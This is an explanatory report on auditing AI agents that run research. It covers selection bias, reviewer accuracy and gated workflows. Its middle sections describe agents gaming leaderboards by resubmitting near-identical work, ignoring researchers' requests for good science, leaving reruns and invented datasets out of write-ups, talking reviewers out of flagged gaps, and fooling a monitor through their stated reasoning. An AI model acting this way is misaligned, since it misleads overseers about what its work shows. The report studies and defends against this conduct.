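| Tries | Chance of reaching 73% if the method is no better than the baseline | Chance if it is 3 points better | Likelihood ratio |
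|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 50% | 7.5 |
| 10 | 50% | 99.9% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 75% | over 99.9% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.0 |

A reader who sees only "73%" in the report can't tell which row applies.

A chart of the best score so far is misleading because it never goes down. If 100 tries are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the *k*th try has a 1 in *k* chance of setting a new record. That gives an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2 records, counting the first, so the chart rises even though nothing has improved. A plot of every score is more useful, because a real improvement usually raises the typical score as well as the best one.

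### Lucky tests and lucky models

Testing on fresh data doesn't remove luck in training. The calculation above assumes that all the chance is in the measurement, but some trained models really do come out better than others. If these differences account for half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) and the test accounts for the other half, the winner's five-point lead shrinks by half on fresh data, giving an expected score of 72.5%.

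That model really is better, and someone who only needs one good model can use it. But the method that produced it is no better than before, so training with new seeds would again average 70%. Testing a claim about a model therefore requires fresh data, and testing a claim about a method also requires new training runs.

### Agents that resubmit until they get lucky

In 2026 the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described three automated research runs. The team gives each task to 4–6 Claude agents, which typically work for about 16 hours and submit a couple of hundred pull requests, each with a hypothesis and a result. The system scores every submission on a hidden metric and posts the score on a leaderboard. In two of the runs, agents resubmitted nearly the same work in the hope of a lucky score. Arcadia calls the metric held-out, but it isn't held-out in any useful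 sense if agents can resubmit until their score goes up.

In one task, agents had to teach a model groups of invented associations, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in a missing item from the others. The best score climbed steadily, and the researcher in charge thought all the agents had done valuable work. But one agent decided the hidden metric was "noise-dominated" and made more than ten submissions in a row with nearly identical settings. Another dismissed the public metric as uninformative and tuned its work directly on the hidden one. Arcadia doesn't think this spoiled the run as a whole, but it worries that researchers who ask an AI to analyse the logs will mostly look for what they already expect.

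A more open-ended task went much worse. The agents had to gather evidence for the claim that Claude's opinions have "parasitised" the AI safety community, and write a blog post arguing for it, which a language model scored. After about 150 submissions, the post's content had barely changed. The agents had worked out how the judge scored and concluded that it was noisy. All of them ended up resubmitting the same text in the hope of a higher score, which could only come from noise.

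When the researchers intervened and asked for good science, the agents kept following their original instruction to maximise the score. A second run with a different model, more time and no interventions had much the same result. Arcadia points out that fixing the conclusion in advance may have encouraged the behaviour, because the agents could have inferred that misrepresentation was acceptable.

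The most successful run was the one with a broken metric. Its goal was to train a model to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, that would survive further training on unrelated data. Submissions reached the top score almost immediately, so the agents had nothing to gain by resubmitting. They built their own harder tests and used them to find backdoors that survived. The agents behaved in roughly the same way when the run was repeated with one fewer agent.

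Arcadia's explanation is that the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task because they could no longer pursue the score. That is plausible, but the three tasks differed in many other ways, and the blog post had a much vaguer goal. The success also depended on tests the agents wrote themselves, and their descriptions of the work became harder to understand as the run went on.

### Asking the agent during the run

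Arcadia found most of these problems by copying an agent's conversation partway through and asking the copy what it was working on. A judge model then rated from 0 to 100 how well the agent's goal matched what the researchers wanted. These check-ins also found good work in the second blog-post run, which the researcher had dismissed. After a restart cleared its context, one agent stopped resubmitting and began collecting data from an online forum. It went back to trying to raise its score after it lost first place on the leaderboard.

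An agent can lie when it answers check-in questions, and Arcadia warns against relying on check-ins too heavily. A reader of Arcadia's account also objected that one question, whether the agent would behave differently without competition, gives the agent a strong hint. The submissions are better evidence. An auditor who compares each submission with the previous one and finds that only the seed has changed, or nothing at all, doesn't need to interview the agent.

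Another reader had tried to prevent the problem by telling the agent about a final test. Claude Fable had to write an algorithm that redraws pictures with polygons, and its instructions said that only the algorithm's error on unseen pictures mattered. It could submit versions for scoring on a separate set of pictures, and had to submit at least 20. The last 13 were the same algorithm with different seeds. The quota may have contributed, since an agent that runs out of ideas after seven submissions still has to make 13 more. Any limit on submissions should therefore be a maximum, with the agent free to stop early.

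### What the write-up leaves out

Resubmission does more damage when the report doesn't mention it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises early results from InnovationEval, an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with those of SDPO, a technique that human researchers had published too recently for either model to know.

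Both agents struggled to make progress and began repeating near-identical training runs. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

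Fable's technique turned out not to improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. When Epoch excluded the out-of-scope gains and compared scores after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%.

According to *Beyond fabrication*, the agents submitted the best result for each dataset separately, which inflates an average more than choosing the best single run does. Suppose ten equally good runs are scored on four datasets, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 2 points on each. An agent that picks the run with the best average gains about 1.5 points by luck. If it picks the best run for each dataset, it gains about 3.1 points, and the resulting average may not be the score of any single model.

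The write-ups also described the agents' new mechanisms in detail, although these did little. A reviewer can test whether a mechanism matters by removing it, changing nothing else, and repeating the runs. If the score stays the same, the improvement came from something else.

Even a real improvement may not be new. GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch tested later, got the highest score of any model by building on a partial copy of SDPO. It had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and it searched the starting code for the name "SDPO", but its write-up didn't mention the technique. All these results come from one research problem, so they can't show how often agents report their work this way.

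### Selection built into the system

An agent can report a selected result without choosing to, if the software around it makes the selection. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run a whole machine-learning project, from idea to paper. Both generate several candidate experiments and give their test scores to a language model, which picks the ones to develop or report.

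To find out whether those scores affect the choice, Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates whose ranking was the same on training, validation and test data. (Validation data is for choosing between versions, and test data is for measuring the final one.) They then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. Each system chose 200 times under each condition.

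| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

If the systems had ignored the test scores, the reversal would have made no difference. But the altered records look strange, and a careful person might also hesitate over a candidate with excellent validation results and a terrible test score. The experiment shows that test scores influence the choice, but not how much this inflated the results of any actual paper. If the test scores of five equally good candidates vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, choosing the highest would add about 2.3 points on average. Hiding the test scores until the system has chosen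 would prevent this.

Luo and colleagues also looked for three other problems, using an invented task that neither system could have seen before. The task was to classify rows of coloured shapes by a hidden rule.

AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory each had to pick four of 20 benchmark datasets. When AI Scientist v2 saw no earlier results for the datasets, the easiest group made up 18.0% of its choices. That share rose to 47.1% when it saw a reference score for each dataset, with higher scores for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and took the first four on the list in 82.4% of runs.

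To test AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory for data leakage, researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a legitimate method should score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data, but AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in another. In those runs, it had used a small sample of the data or made up its own dataset, and its papers didn't always mention this. Agent Laboratory also did this in two runs and didn't disclose it in either.

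To test for metric misuse, the researchers let Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2 report either or both of two equally valid measures of accuracy, and arranged the data so that one would look better. Neither system consistently chose the flattering one. Agent Laboratory followed the order of the instructions, reporting only the shape-based measure in all 20 runs where it was listed first. AI Scientist v2 sometimes replaced both with measures of its own.

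NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which covers a 2026 talk by Shah, says that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. The paper makes a narrower claim, that the agents used reduced or invented datasets without disclosing it. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously". The underlying models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date, but a newer model in the same setup would still see the test scores before choosing.

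### How much logs and code help

A paper that reports only the best of several runs looks the same as one based on a single run. To measure how much difference this makes to a reviewer, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each of the four problems, half of them with the problem, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find it.

| What the reviewing model received | Flawed projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
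|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47.0% | 44.3% | 51.4% | 1.06 |
| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% | 2.6 |

Reviewing the paper alone established almost nothing. Adding logs and code raised accuracy from 53.5% to 70.0% for selection after the fact and from 45.5% to 80.0% for data leakage, the biggest gain. But leakage was easier to find than it might be in practice, because the researchers planted the examples by hand and changed the logs to match.

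### How to test a claimed improvement

The software that runs the experiments should log every attempt, including crashes, abandoned runs and versions that the agent scored but didn't submit. The count of attempts has to include all the agents that share a leaderboard. If five agents make 40 submissions each and the report gives the best score, that score is the best of 200, even if the winning agent's log lists only 40. An auditor can compare the reported score with the rest of the log. If 100 scores average 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, a best score of 75% is about what chance would produce if all the attempts were equally good.

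Before the agent starts, someone should set a maximum number of submissions and write down how to choose the final version, for example "the highest average validation score over three seeds". The rule should also name the datasets and the metric, since choosing those afterwards is selection too. Giving the agent a rounded score, or a score only once a day, makes it harder for the agent to exploit small random differences.

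The chosen version then gets one score on data that no agent has used. If the result is disappointing and the agent revises its method, that data has become part of development, and the next version needs new data. Agents that take turns using the same "final" test can easily break this rule without noticing.

For a claim about a method, the next step is to retrain both the new method and the baseline with new seeds. If the 2-point standard deviation comes entirely from training, then with ten runs of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 2 × √(2/10), or about 0.9 points. A true gain of 3 points would stand out clearly, while a method that had won by luck would show no gain on average. More seeds don't help if the test is too small, because every run answers the same questions. The baseline also needs as much tuning as the new method, since the best of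 100 runs will usually beat a single run even when the two methods are equally good.

When no fresh data is left and repeating the training is too expensive, the auditor can correct for the number of tries. A common method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tries. For one try and a 5% chance, a score has to exceed the baseline's 70% by 1.64 standard deviations, which means reaching 73.3%. For 100 tries, each one is allowed only a 0.05% chance, and the threshold rises to 76.6%.

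This protects against methods that won by luck, but it also rejects good ones. If one of 100 different methods were really 3 points better than the baseline, it would reach 76.6% only about 4% of the time. Testing the few best candidates on fresh data is much more likely to find it. If the agent kept no record of its failed attempts, the auditor doesn't know how many attempts to divide by, so only a new test can settle the claim.

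## Using AI and human reviewers to catch unsupported work

Tracing numbers, reading code and rerunning experiments take time, so people often hand the job to another AI agent and act on its verdict. But the agent's approval is little evidence that a paper is sound if it approves unsound papers nearly as often as sound ones. How often it approves unsound papers depends on which files it can open, its instructions and which model it uses.

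### Reviewing the paper or the whole project

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ResearchArena, an experiment in which three coding agents wrote 117 computer-science papers. Each agent chose its own ideas and ran the experiments. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads only the manuscript, scored every paper from 0 to 10. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code and logs, and the researchers inspected every project themselves.

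| Agent | Score from the manuscript alone | Score with code and logs | Papers that don't match their files | Papers with fake references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

When reviewers saw only the manuscript, Claude Code's papers did as well as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, which scored 5.42. The Stanford system's reviews amounted to an "accept" for 41% of Claude Code's papers and 13% of Codex's, although Claude Code's papers were six times as likely not to match their files. When reviewers could also see the files, the two agents scored about the same. Codex's papers had a different weakness, which readers can see without the files: 41% rested on too few experiments, and many of those called themselves pilot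 studies. The researchers judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

The drop in scores doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the files, because the second round also used different models and instructions. That round included no human papers, whose scores might also have dropped. Comparing topics within the experiment is more informative. On topics that needed a graphics processor, where experiments are harder to run correctly, the manuscript-only reviewer scored Kimi Code's papers 0.20 points higher than on other topics, while the reviewers with file access scored them 0.50 points lower.

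The Stanford system also approved 76% of a sample of papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of a sample that it had rejected, so it was about 1.5 times as likely to approve an accepted paper as a rejected one. Human reviewers' scores separated the two groups much better, but this is partly because conferences use those scores to decide which papers to accept.

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer agent in September. The agent's papers average 5.7 from the same Stanford reviewer, above the average for accepted papers. That is weak evidence of quality, because accepted papers in ResearchArena scored only 0.25 points more than rejected ones. The developers' audits are much better evidence. The developers reran the code and got the reported numbers, compared the written method with the program, and found no invented references among 1,814. Those audits found nothing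 wrong, so it would help to know whether they would fail a paper with a known fault.

Research systems differ in what they let their reviewers see. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) gives its final reviewers only the manuscript, in a new conversation. The new conversation keeps the other agents' discussions from influencing them, but without the code or raw data they can't notice that a number is wrong. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) uses a reviewer from a different model family, which reruns the study from its records before the agent revises the paper. This reviewer is just as independent, and rerunning the study also lets it find results that don't match the paper.

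### What the reviewer is told

Access to the files doesn't help much if the reviewer relies on the agent's description of them. In the April post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt found that a separate copy of the model gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple work when told to be critical and not to trust existing write-ups. On harder work, several things went wrong.

Agents sometimes wrote reports that convinced the reviewer they had achieved something when they hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer's instructions named the exact kind of cheating involved. When a reviewer pointed out missing work, the agent would call it future work, a documented limitation or the result of a time limit that didn't exist, and the reviewer often accepted this. The same agents responded much more readily when a human user only hinted that something was missing.

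Reviews were also softer when the agent doing the work launched the reviewer and wrote its instructions. Here is an invented example of such instructions:

```text
The experiments are complete. Please check that the paper is clear
and that its limitations are documented.
```

The first sentence asserts what the reviewer should be checking, and the second invites it to accept any gap that the paper mentions. A person could write this instead:

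```text
Do not rely on the agent's summaries. List the runs that plan.md requires
and find the log for each. Report missing runs, numbers that no log supports,
and any use of test data to choose the method. For each gap, state whether
the paper discloses it and whether the conclusion depends on it.
```

The second version names the kinds of cheating to look for. Greenblatt found that reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating without this guidance. But specific instructions may cause false alarms, so a reviewer should also use them on work known to be sound.

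Greenblatt also found that a reviewer's ratings could be surprisingly poorly correlated with real progress, partly because runs in which the agent cheated achieved less but looked better. If that effect is strong enough, bad work is more likely than good work to get a good review, so a good review should lower a reader's confidence in the work. However, Greenblatt gives no counts.

An agent's explanation can mislead a reviewer even when the reviewer can also see the evidence. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes an Anthropic incident report in which an AI monitor flagged about 1% of a model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. It therefore makes sense to have a reviewer record its findings from the code and logs before it reads the agent's paper.

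### Reviewers tested on known errors

Other results are much more favourable to AI reviewers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces CRED, a benchmark built from economics papers that estimate the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. It measures recall, the share of planted errors that a reviewer finds. On papers with one error each, the best models found about 30% of the errors in early 2025 and five in six by February 2026. In July 2026, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol reached 99%. The lowest price of 50% recall also fell about 90-fold in a year.

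A planted error is usually easier to find than an agent's own, because a number changed in a sound paper conflicts with the rest of the paper. An agent that misunderstands its data may repeat the same mistake in the code, the tables and the conclusion, so nothing conflicts. Agents' tests were also much better at catching planted bugs than bugs the agents had introduced themselves. CRED covers only the types of error in its codebook, which the researchers expect to extend. Reviewers found a smaller share of the errors when a paper had more than one, as many agents' papers do.

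Recall alone doesn't show how far to trust a reviewer, because one that objects to every paper could find every error. Readers also need to know the reviewer's precision, the share of its objections that are right. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision only for an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so the 99% recall figure has no matching precision figure.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (May 2025) tested models on published papers with errors that were later confirmed. The best model found 21.1% of the errors, with a precision of 6.1%, or about 15 wrong objections for each right one. Some of the objections counted as wrong may have been real errors that nobody had recorded. Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures are out of date. A test of current models on real errors would be more informative than another test with planted errors.

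### Turning criticisms into code

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, describes a much larger experiment that shows what changes when reviewers test their objections. Maier (2026) summarises the results in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. Most of the studies were small experiments on language models, so a reviewer could check them by running code.

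The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Its text-only referees raised the right objection to 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they also raised it against 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. The objection therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1.1 as evidence that a draft still needed correcting. All 21 text-only judges tested also failed a basic control that used text with its words scrambled, which anyone can run on their own reviewer in a few minutes.

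An agent acting as guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data.

| Criticism | Overturned the main conclusion | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 77 | 79 | 156 |
| Minor | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| Total | 101 | 175 | 276 |

About half of the referees' major criticisms overturned a study's main conclusion, so the referees were good at suggesting what to test. They were much worse at judging which criticisms mattered. An author who relied on their ratings would have dismissed 24 minor criticisms that were fatal, and abandoned a conclusion 79 times over a major criticism when the test didn't contradict it. A test script can also be wrong, so a person should read it before acting on a surprising result.

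Reading the code also worked well. When the referees were unavailable because the journal had run out of credit, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, an agent examined its own submission and found that the benchmark's answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

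Agents in the same study also recomputed main findings from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. That confirms the reported numbers, but a study with leaked answers would have passed too. The scripts were more informative because each tested a specific reason the conclusion might be wrong.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the AI agents produced more rigorous research than humans. According to Maier, that comparison relies on two Gemini models that read only the text, a kind of reviewer that did badly in the rest of the study. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from one laboratory, and papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human papers.

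### Different judges, different verdicts

Reviewers can disagree even when they have the same files and instructions. *Beyond fabrication* used Claude Opus 5.5 to regrade 30 of the papers that GPT-6 Astra had judged for *Into the Unknown*, with the same prompt and rubric.

| | Opus 5.5 passed | Opus 5.5 failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra passed | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Astra failed | 7 | 17 | 24 |
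| Total | 12 | 18 | 30 |

Opus 5.5 passed twice as many papers as Astra. On average, it failed about 11% of the items in a paper's integrity rubric, and Astra failed about 16%. With around 18 items per paper, that is a difference of only about one item, but a single failed item fails the paper.

Nobody has checked which judge was right. Compared with Astra, Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards agents that use Anthropic's models. It may favour its own developer's models, but with only 30 papers the pattern could be chance. Both judges found the fewest faults in the OpenAI agents' papers, so their ranking of the developers is more reliable than either pass rate.

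Each judge gave the same verdict on at least 93% of items when it graded a paper again. Taking the majority verdict from four runs of one judge therefore removes some random variation, but it can't correct a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient. The choice of model can matter even more in ordinary peer review. Torres (2026), in *No. 032*, a newsletter about AI in science, mentions a preprint in which recommendations on the same papers varied sixfold between models.

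A judge may also look at too little of the paper. The rubric has only two or three items per paper about tracing numbers, while the Opus 5.5 papers the researchers examined averaged about 150 numerical claims each. Astra found Opus 5.5 mostly reliable on those few items, but the program that traces numbers to result files could certify only 14% of Opus 5.5's claims, about the same share as for much weaker agents. The researchers suspect that the agent reported its headline numbers carefully and the rest less carefully, but they haven't labelled enough of its numbers to be sure.

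Adding more stages of criticism doesn't necessarily make a reviewer more accurate. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a study from ICML 2026, tested systems in which several agents propose, criticise and try to refute scientific claims. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o answered "uncertain" so often that many conditions had no meaningful error rate. GPT-5.4 called nearly every claim valid, and 75% of the claims it accepted were false.

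That 75% depends heavily on how many false claims the researchers included, because if a reviewer accepts everything, the share of false claims among those it accepts is the same as among those it received. But a system that accepts nearly everything has still failed as a reviewer. For all five models in the study, having the model repeatedly refine its own answer increased the share of accepted claims that were false.

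### What an "accept" means for 100 papers

Suppose agents write 100 papers, of which 80 have a serious flaw and 20 are sound. An AI reviewer rejects 80% of the flawed papers (its recall) and 25% of the sound ones (its false-alarm rate).

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Sound | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

Only 15 of the 31 accepted papers (48%) are sound. The reviewer is useful, since an acceptance raises the probability that a paper is sound from 20% to 48%, a likelihood ratio of 0.75 / 0.20 = 3.75. But someone who relied on every accepted paper would be wrong about half the time. A rejection is more reliable, because 64 of the 69 rejected papers (93%) are flawed.

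The results change a lot with the reviewer's two error rates:

| Reviewer | Flawed papers accepted | Sound papers accepted | Chance that an accepted paper is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 48%, false alarms 24% | 41.6 | 15.2 | 27% |
| Recall 80%, false alarms 25% | 16 | 15 | 48% |
| Recall 99%, false alarms 25% | 0.8 | 15 | 95% |
| Recall 99%, false alarms 90% | 0.8 | 2 | 71% |
| Recall 99%, false alarms 99% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20% |

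The first row uses the Stanford reviewer's rates on ICLR papers, with rejection by the conference as a rough proxy for a flawed paper. In the last row, the reviewer has the same recall as the best model on CRED, but its verdict is worthless because it rejects sound papers as often as flawed ones.

The share of flawed papers matters as much as the reviewer's accuracy. A share of 80 in 100 is close to the integrity failure rate in *Into the Unknown*, but only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers failed there. At that rate, about 27 papers in 100 would be flawed, and a paper accepted by the reviewer with 80% recall and 25% false alarms would have a 91% chance of being sound.

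If a second reviewer with the same error rates also accepted the paper, and its mistakes were independent of the first reviewer's, the 48% would rise to 78%. If it made exactly the same mistakes as the first, its approval would add nothing. Two copies of one model with the same instructions are probably closer to the second case. Using another model family should help, as should giving one reviewer the paper and the other only the code and logs.

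### Where human time is best spent

People can't check everything agents produce. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), groups of agents worked for a few weeks and produced notes, papers, proofs and code that the researchers estimate would take them months to review. The paper also cites a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

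If the aim is to avoid relying on bad work, a person should start with the papers that the AI reviewer accepted, because those are the ones people will use. In the example above, about half of them are flawed. Rereading the 69 rejected papers would recover just five sound ones, which is worthwhile only if good papers are rare and valuable. If there isn't time to read every accepted paper, the person should start with those that have the most important results, along with a few picked at random. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found confidence scores too unreliable to justify skipping the papers on which the AI reviewer is most confident.

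Checking the randomly picked papers also tests the reviewer. If a person carefully checks ten accepted papers and finds five flawed, the reviewer isn't good enough to use alone. Even if all ten are sound, about a quarter of the accepted papers could still be flawed.

The AI reviewer can give the file and line behind each finding, or a short script that tests it. A person can then check that evidence for the few claims on which the conclusion depends, without repeating the whole review. If the reviewer finds no problems, it should list which runs it opened and which claims it couldn't check, so that the person can check that result too.

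Human reviewers should spend most of their effort on checking what a result means, because the agents in the 936-agent study were weakest at this. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. An experiment that is too small can also miss a real effect, and comparing the paper with its logs would not reveal that mistake. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. The numbers were presumably in the logs, but someone had to recognise that they came from service errors.

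When a machine checks a mathematical proof, the part left for a person to read can be small but still require an expert. Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, examined ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 with machine-checked proofs. The proofs were 379 times the size of the statements that a person had to read (20.6 megabytes against 55.6 kilobytes). Those statements still needed an expert because they used 218 definitions written for the purpose instead of ones that mathematicians had already vetted. Four weeks after publication, people still disputed whether one of the formal statements meant what OpenAI claimed.

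## Building a workflow with gates

It helps to run the checks on an agent's work in a fixed order, with programs doing as much as possible before a person looks. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a set of methods for doing economic theory research with agents, orders its gates from least to most effort, so a claim that fails early wastes little time.

In an invented example, an agent has to write an instruction that makes a chatbot less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with users who are wrong. Each of 200 test prompts contains a question and the user's wrong answer to it. Another language model, the grader, decides whether the chatbot's reply agrees with the wrong answer. The agent reports that its instruction lowered the sycophancy rate from 40% (80 replies) to 25% (50 replies).

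| Gate | Who or what decides | Extra cost in the example |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the run:** written plan | A person, not the agent doing the work | 20 minutes |
| **During the run:** protected log of every attempt | The software that launches the runs | None after set-up |
| **Before acceptance:** coverage of the plan | A program | Seconds |
| Controls | A program, using a person's labels | 1 hour |
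| Deliberate breakage | A program or a second agent | 200 chatbot replies |
| Clean rerun | A server that the agent can't change | 600 chatbot replies |
| Tracing of headline numbers | A program, then a person | 10 minutes |
| **At sign-off:** statement of what nobody checked | The person who will rely on the result | 10 minutes |

Each gate below has its own planted fault, in an experiment that is otherwise sound.

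### Before the run

The plan states the claim, the runs, the controls and when to stop:

```text
Claim     The new instruction lowers sycophancy by at least 10 points.
Runs      Old and new instruction, each on the same 200 test prompts and
          on 100 prompts where the user is right. 600 replies in all.
Controls  60 sycophantic replies and 60 sound ones, with a person's labels.
          The grader must judge at least 57 of each correctly.
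Attempts  At most 10 versions, compared on 100 development prompts.
          The best one goes to the test prompts, once.
Stop      After the test run, whatever the result.
```

If the instruction has no effect, a single test will still reach the threshold, a fall of 10 points or more, about 2% of the time by chance. If the true fall is 15 points, the test will reach it about 86% of the time. Reaching the threshold once therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 40 in favor of a 15-point fall over no effect.

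The planted fault is that the agent writes its own plan and tests only prompts where the user is wrong. The agent instructs the chatbot to challenge people, so sycophancy does fall to 25%, but the chatbot now also contradicts users who are right. The 100 extra prompts in the person's plan reveal this, because agreement with correct users drops from 96 in 100 to 58.

A plan becomes a formality if the agent can rewrite it after seeing the results, or if the gate relies on the agent's word that it followed the plan. *VeriLoop*, by Yang and colleagues, sets seven conditions for accepting a claim, but four depend on what the agent declares, such as whether it used test data to choose its method. *ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) describes a system that keeps the research question in a file that agents are not allowed to change. Xia and Wang report that writing the plan for one task took less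 than five minutes.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) provide the best measurement of what a fixed plan achieves. A researcher who uses a language model to label data can keep adjusting the prompt until the desired result appears. The paper's remedy is to publish the whole analysis plan first, then run it on the next suitable model released, since nobody could have tuned the prompt for that model. Thomas and colleagues tested 11 configurations on 20 models, in two tasks where the desired finding was false. When a configuration produced the false finding on one model, it failed to do so on the next about 73% of the time. In a test they preregistered, six of seven false findings disappeared.

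Much of this may be due to lucky results failing to repeat. One task asked which of two days' meals had fewer calories, for 100 pairs of days, and counted choosing the second day at least 53% of the time as a false finding. Random guessing would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so a lucky result would fail to repeat about 69% of the time on any new model. The plan still prevents the false finding, but fresh data would too. In the sycophancy experiment, the equivalent is to specify the grader's prompt in the plan and use a later model as the grader.

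*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends written plans for similar reasons. It warns against stopping an experiment when the result looks good, switching outcomes, and reporting only some of the results. All three practices led to more false findings in research on people.

### During the run

The log should record every attempt, and the agent should be unable to edit it. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. It recommends letting only the software that runs the agent write to the log, and using storage that allows additions but no changes. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) also protects the results, by storing a hash of each raw file and recomputing it at the end. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) proposes a "supervision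 log" of every file change made by a person or an agent.

The planted fault is that the agent runs five versions on the test prompts, although the plan allows only one. The rates are 37%, 34%, 25%, 36% and 33%, but only the 25% appears in the report. The log has all five, so the chosen version needs new test prompts.

The log fails if the agent can bypass it, for example by using its own access key to query the chatbot directly. The provider's bill is a useful second count of queries. No one seems to have directly measured what protecting a log achieves, though access to logs and code made the reviewing model in Luo and colleagues' study much more accurate.

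### Before acceptance

**Coverage** comes first because it takes seconds and there is no point in rerunning incomplete work.

The planted fault is that 30 requests under the new instruction time out, and the agent's script counts each missing reply as not sycophantic. The log has 570 replies instead of the planned 600. Of the 170 test replies that arrived under the new instruction, 50, or 29%, were sycophantic.

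This gate is useless if its list of runs comes from the agent's own launcher, as with the "41 / 41 configs" check. It can also be too easy to satisfy. In one of Xia and Wang's examples, a claim that their system is effective passes if three files exist, so three empty files would be enough.

Xia and Wang compared their full set of gates with an ordinary research prompt on 16 tasks, with three runs of each. The share of unsupported claims fell from about 13% to 5%, and removing the evidence gate raised it to about 10%. But a program counted a claim as supported if the report pointed to evidence for it, without judging the quality of that evidence. The agents also made fewer claims with the full set of gates, and the difference between tasks was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08).

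**Controls** here are the 120 labelled replies in the plan.

The grader fails the planted-fault check because it accepts any reply that hedges, such as "You may be right, though some sources disagree." It judges 58 of the 60 sound control replies correctly but only 41 of the 60 sycophantic ones, below the required 57. The new instruction makes the chatbot hedge more, which may explain the whole improvement.

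Controls lose their value if the agent chooses easy ones or tunes the grader on them. Well-chosen controls can make a large difference. In Chen's study, a control using a fixed version of the software cast doubt on two thirds of the apparent successes.

**Deliberate breakage** tests whether the result depends on what it is supposed to depend on. Here, someone uses the old instruction in both conditions. The two rates should then differ only by chance, which would be within about 10 points 95% of the time.

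The planted fault is that the analysis script reads the labels for the new instruction from a file left over from development, so it still reports 40% and 25% when both conditions use the old instruction.

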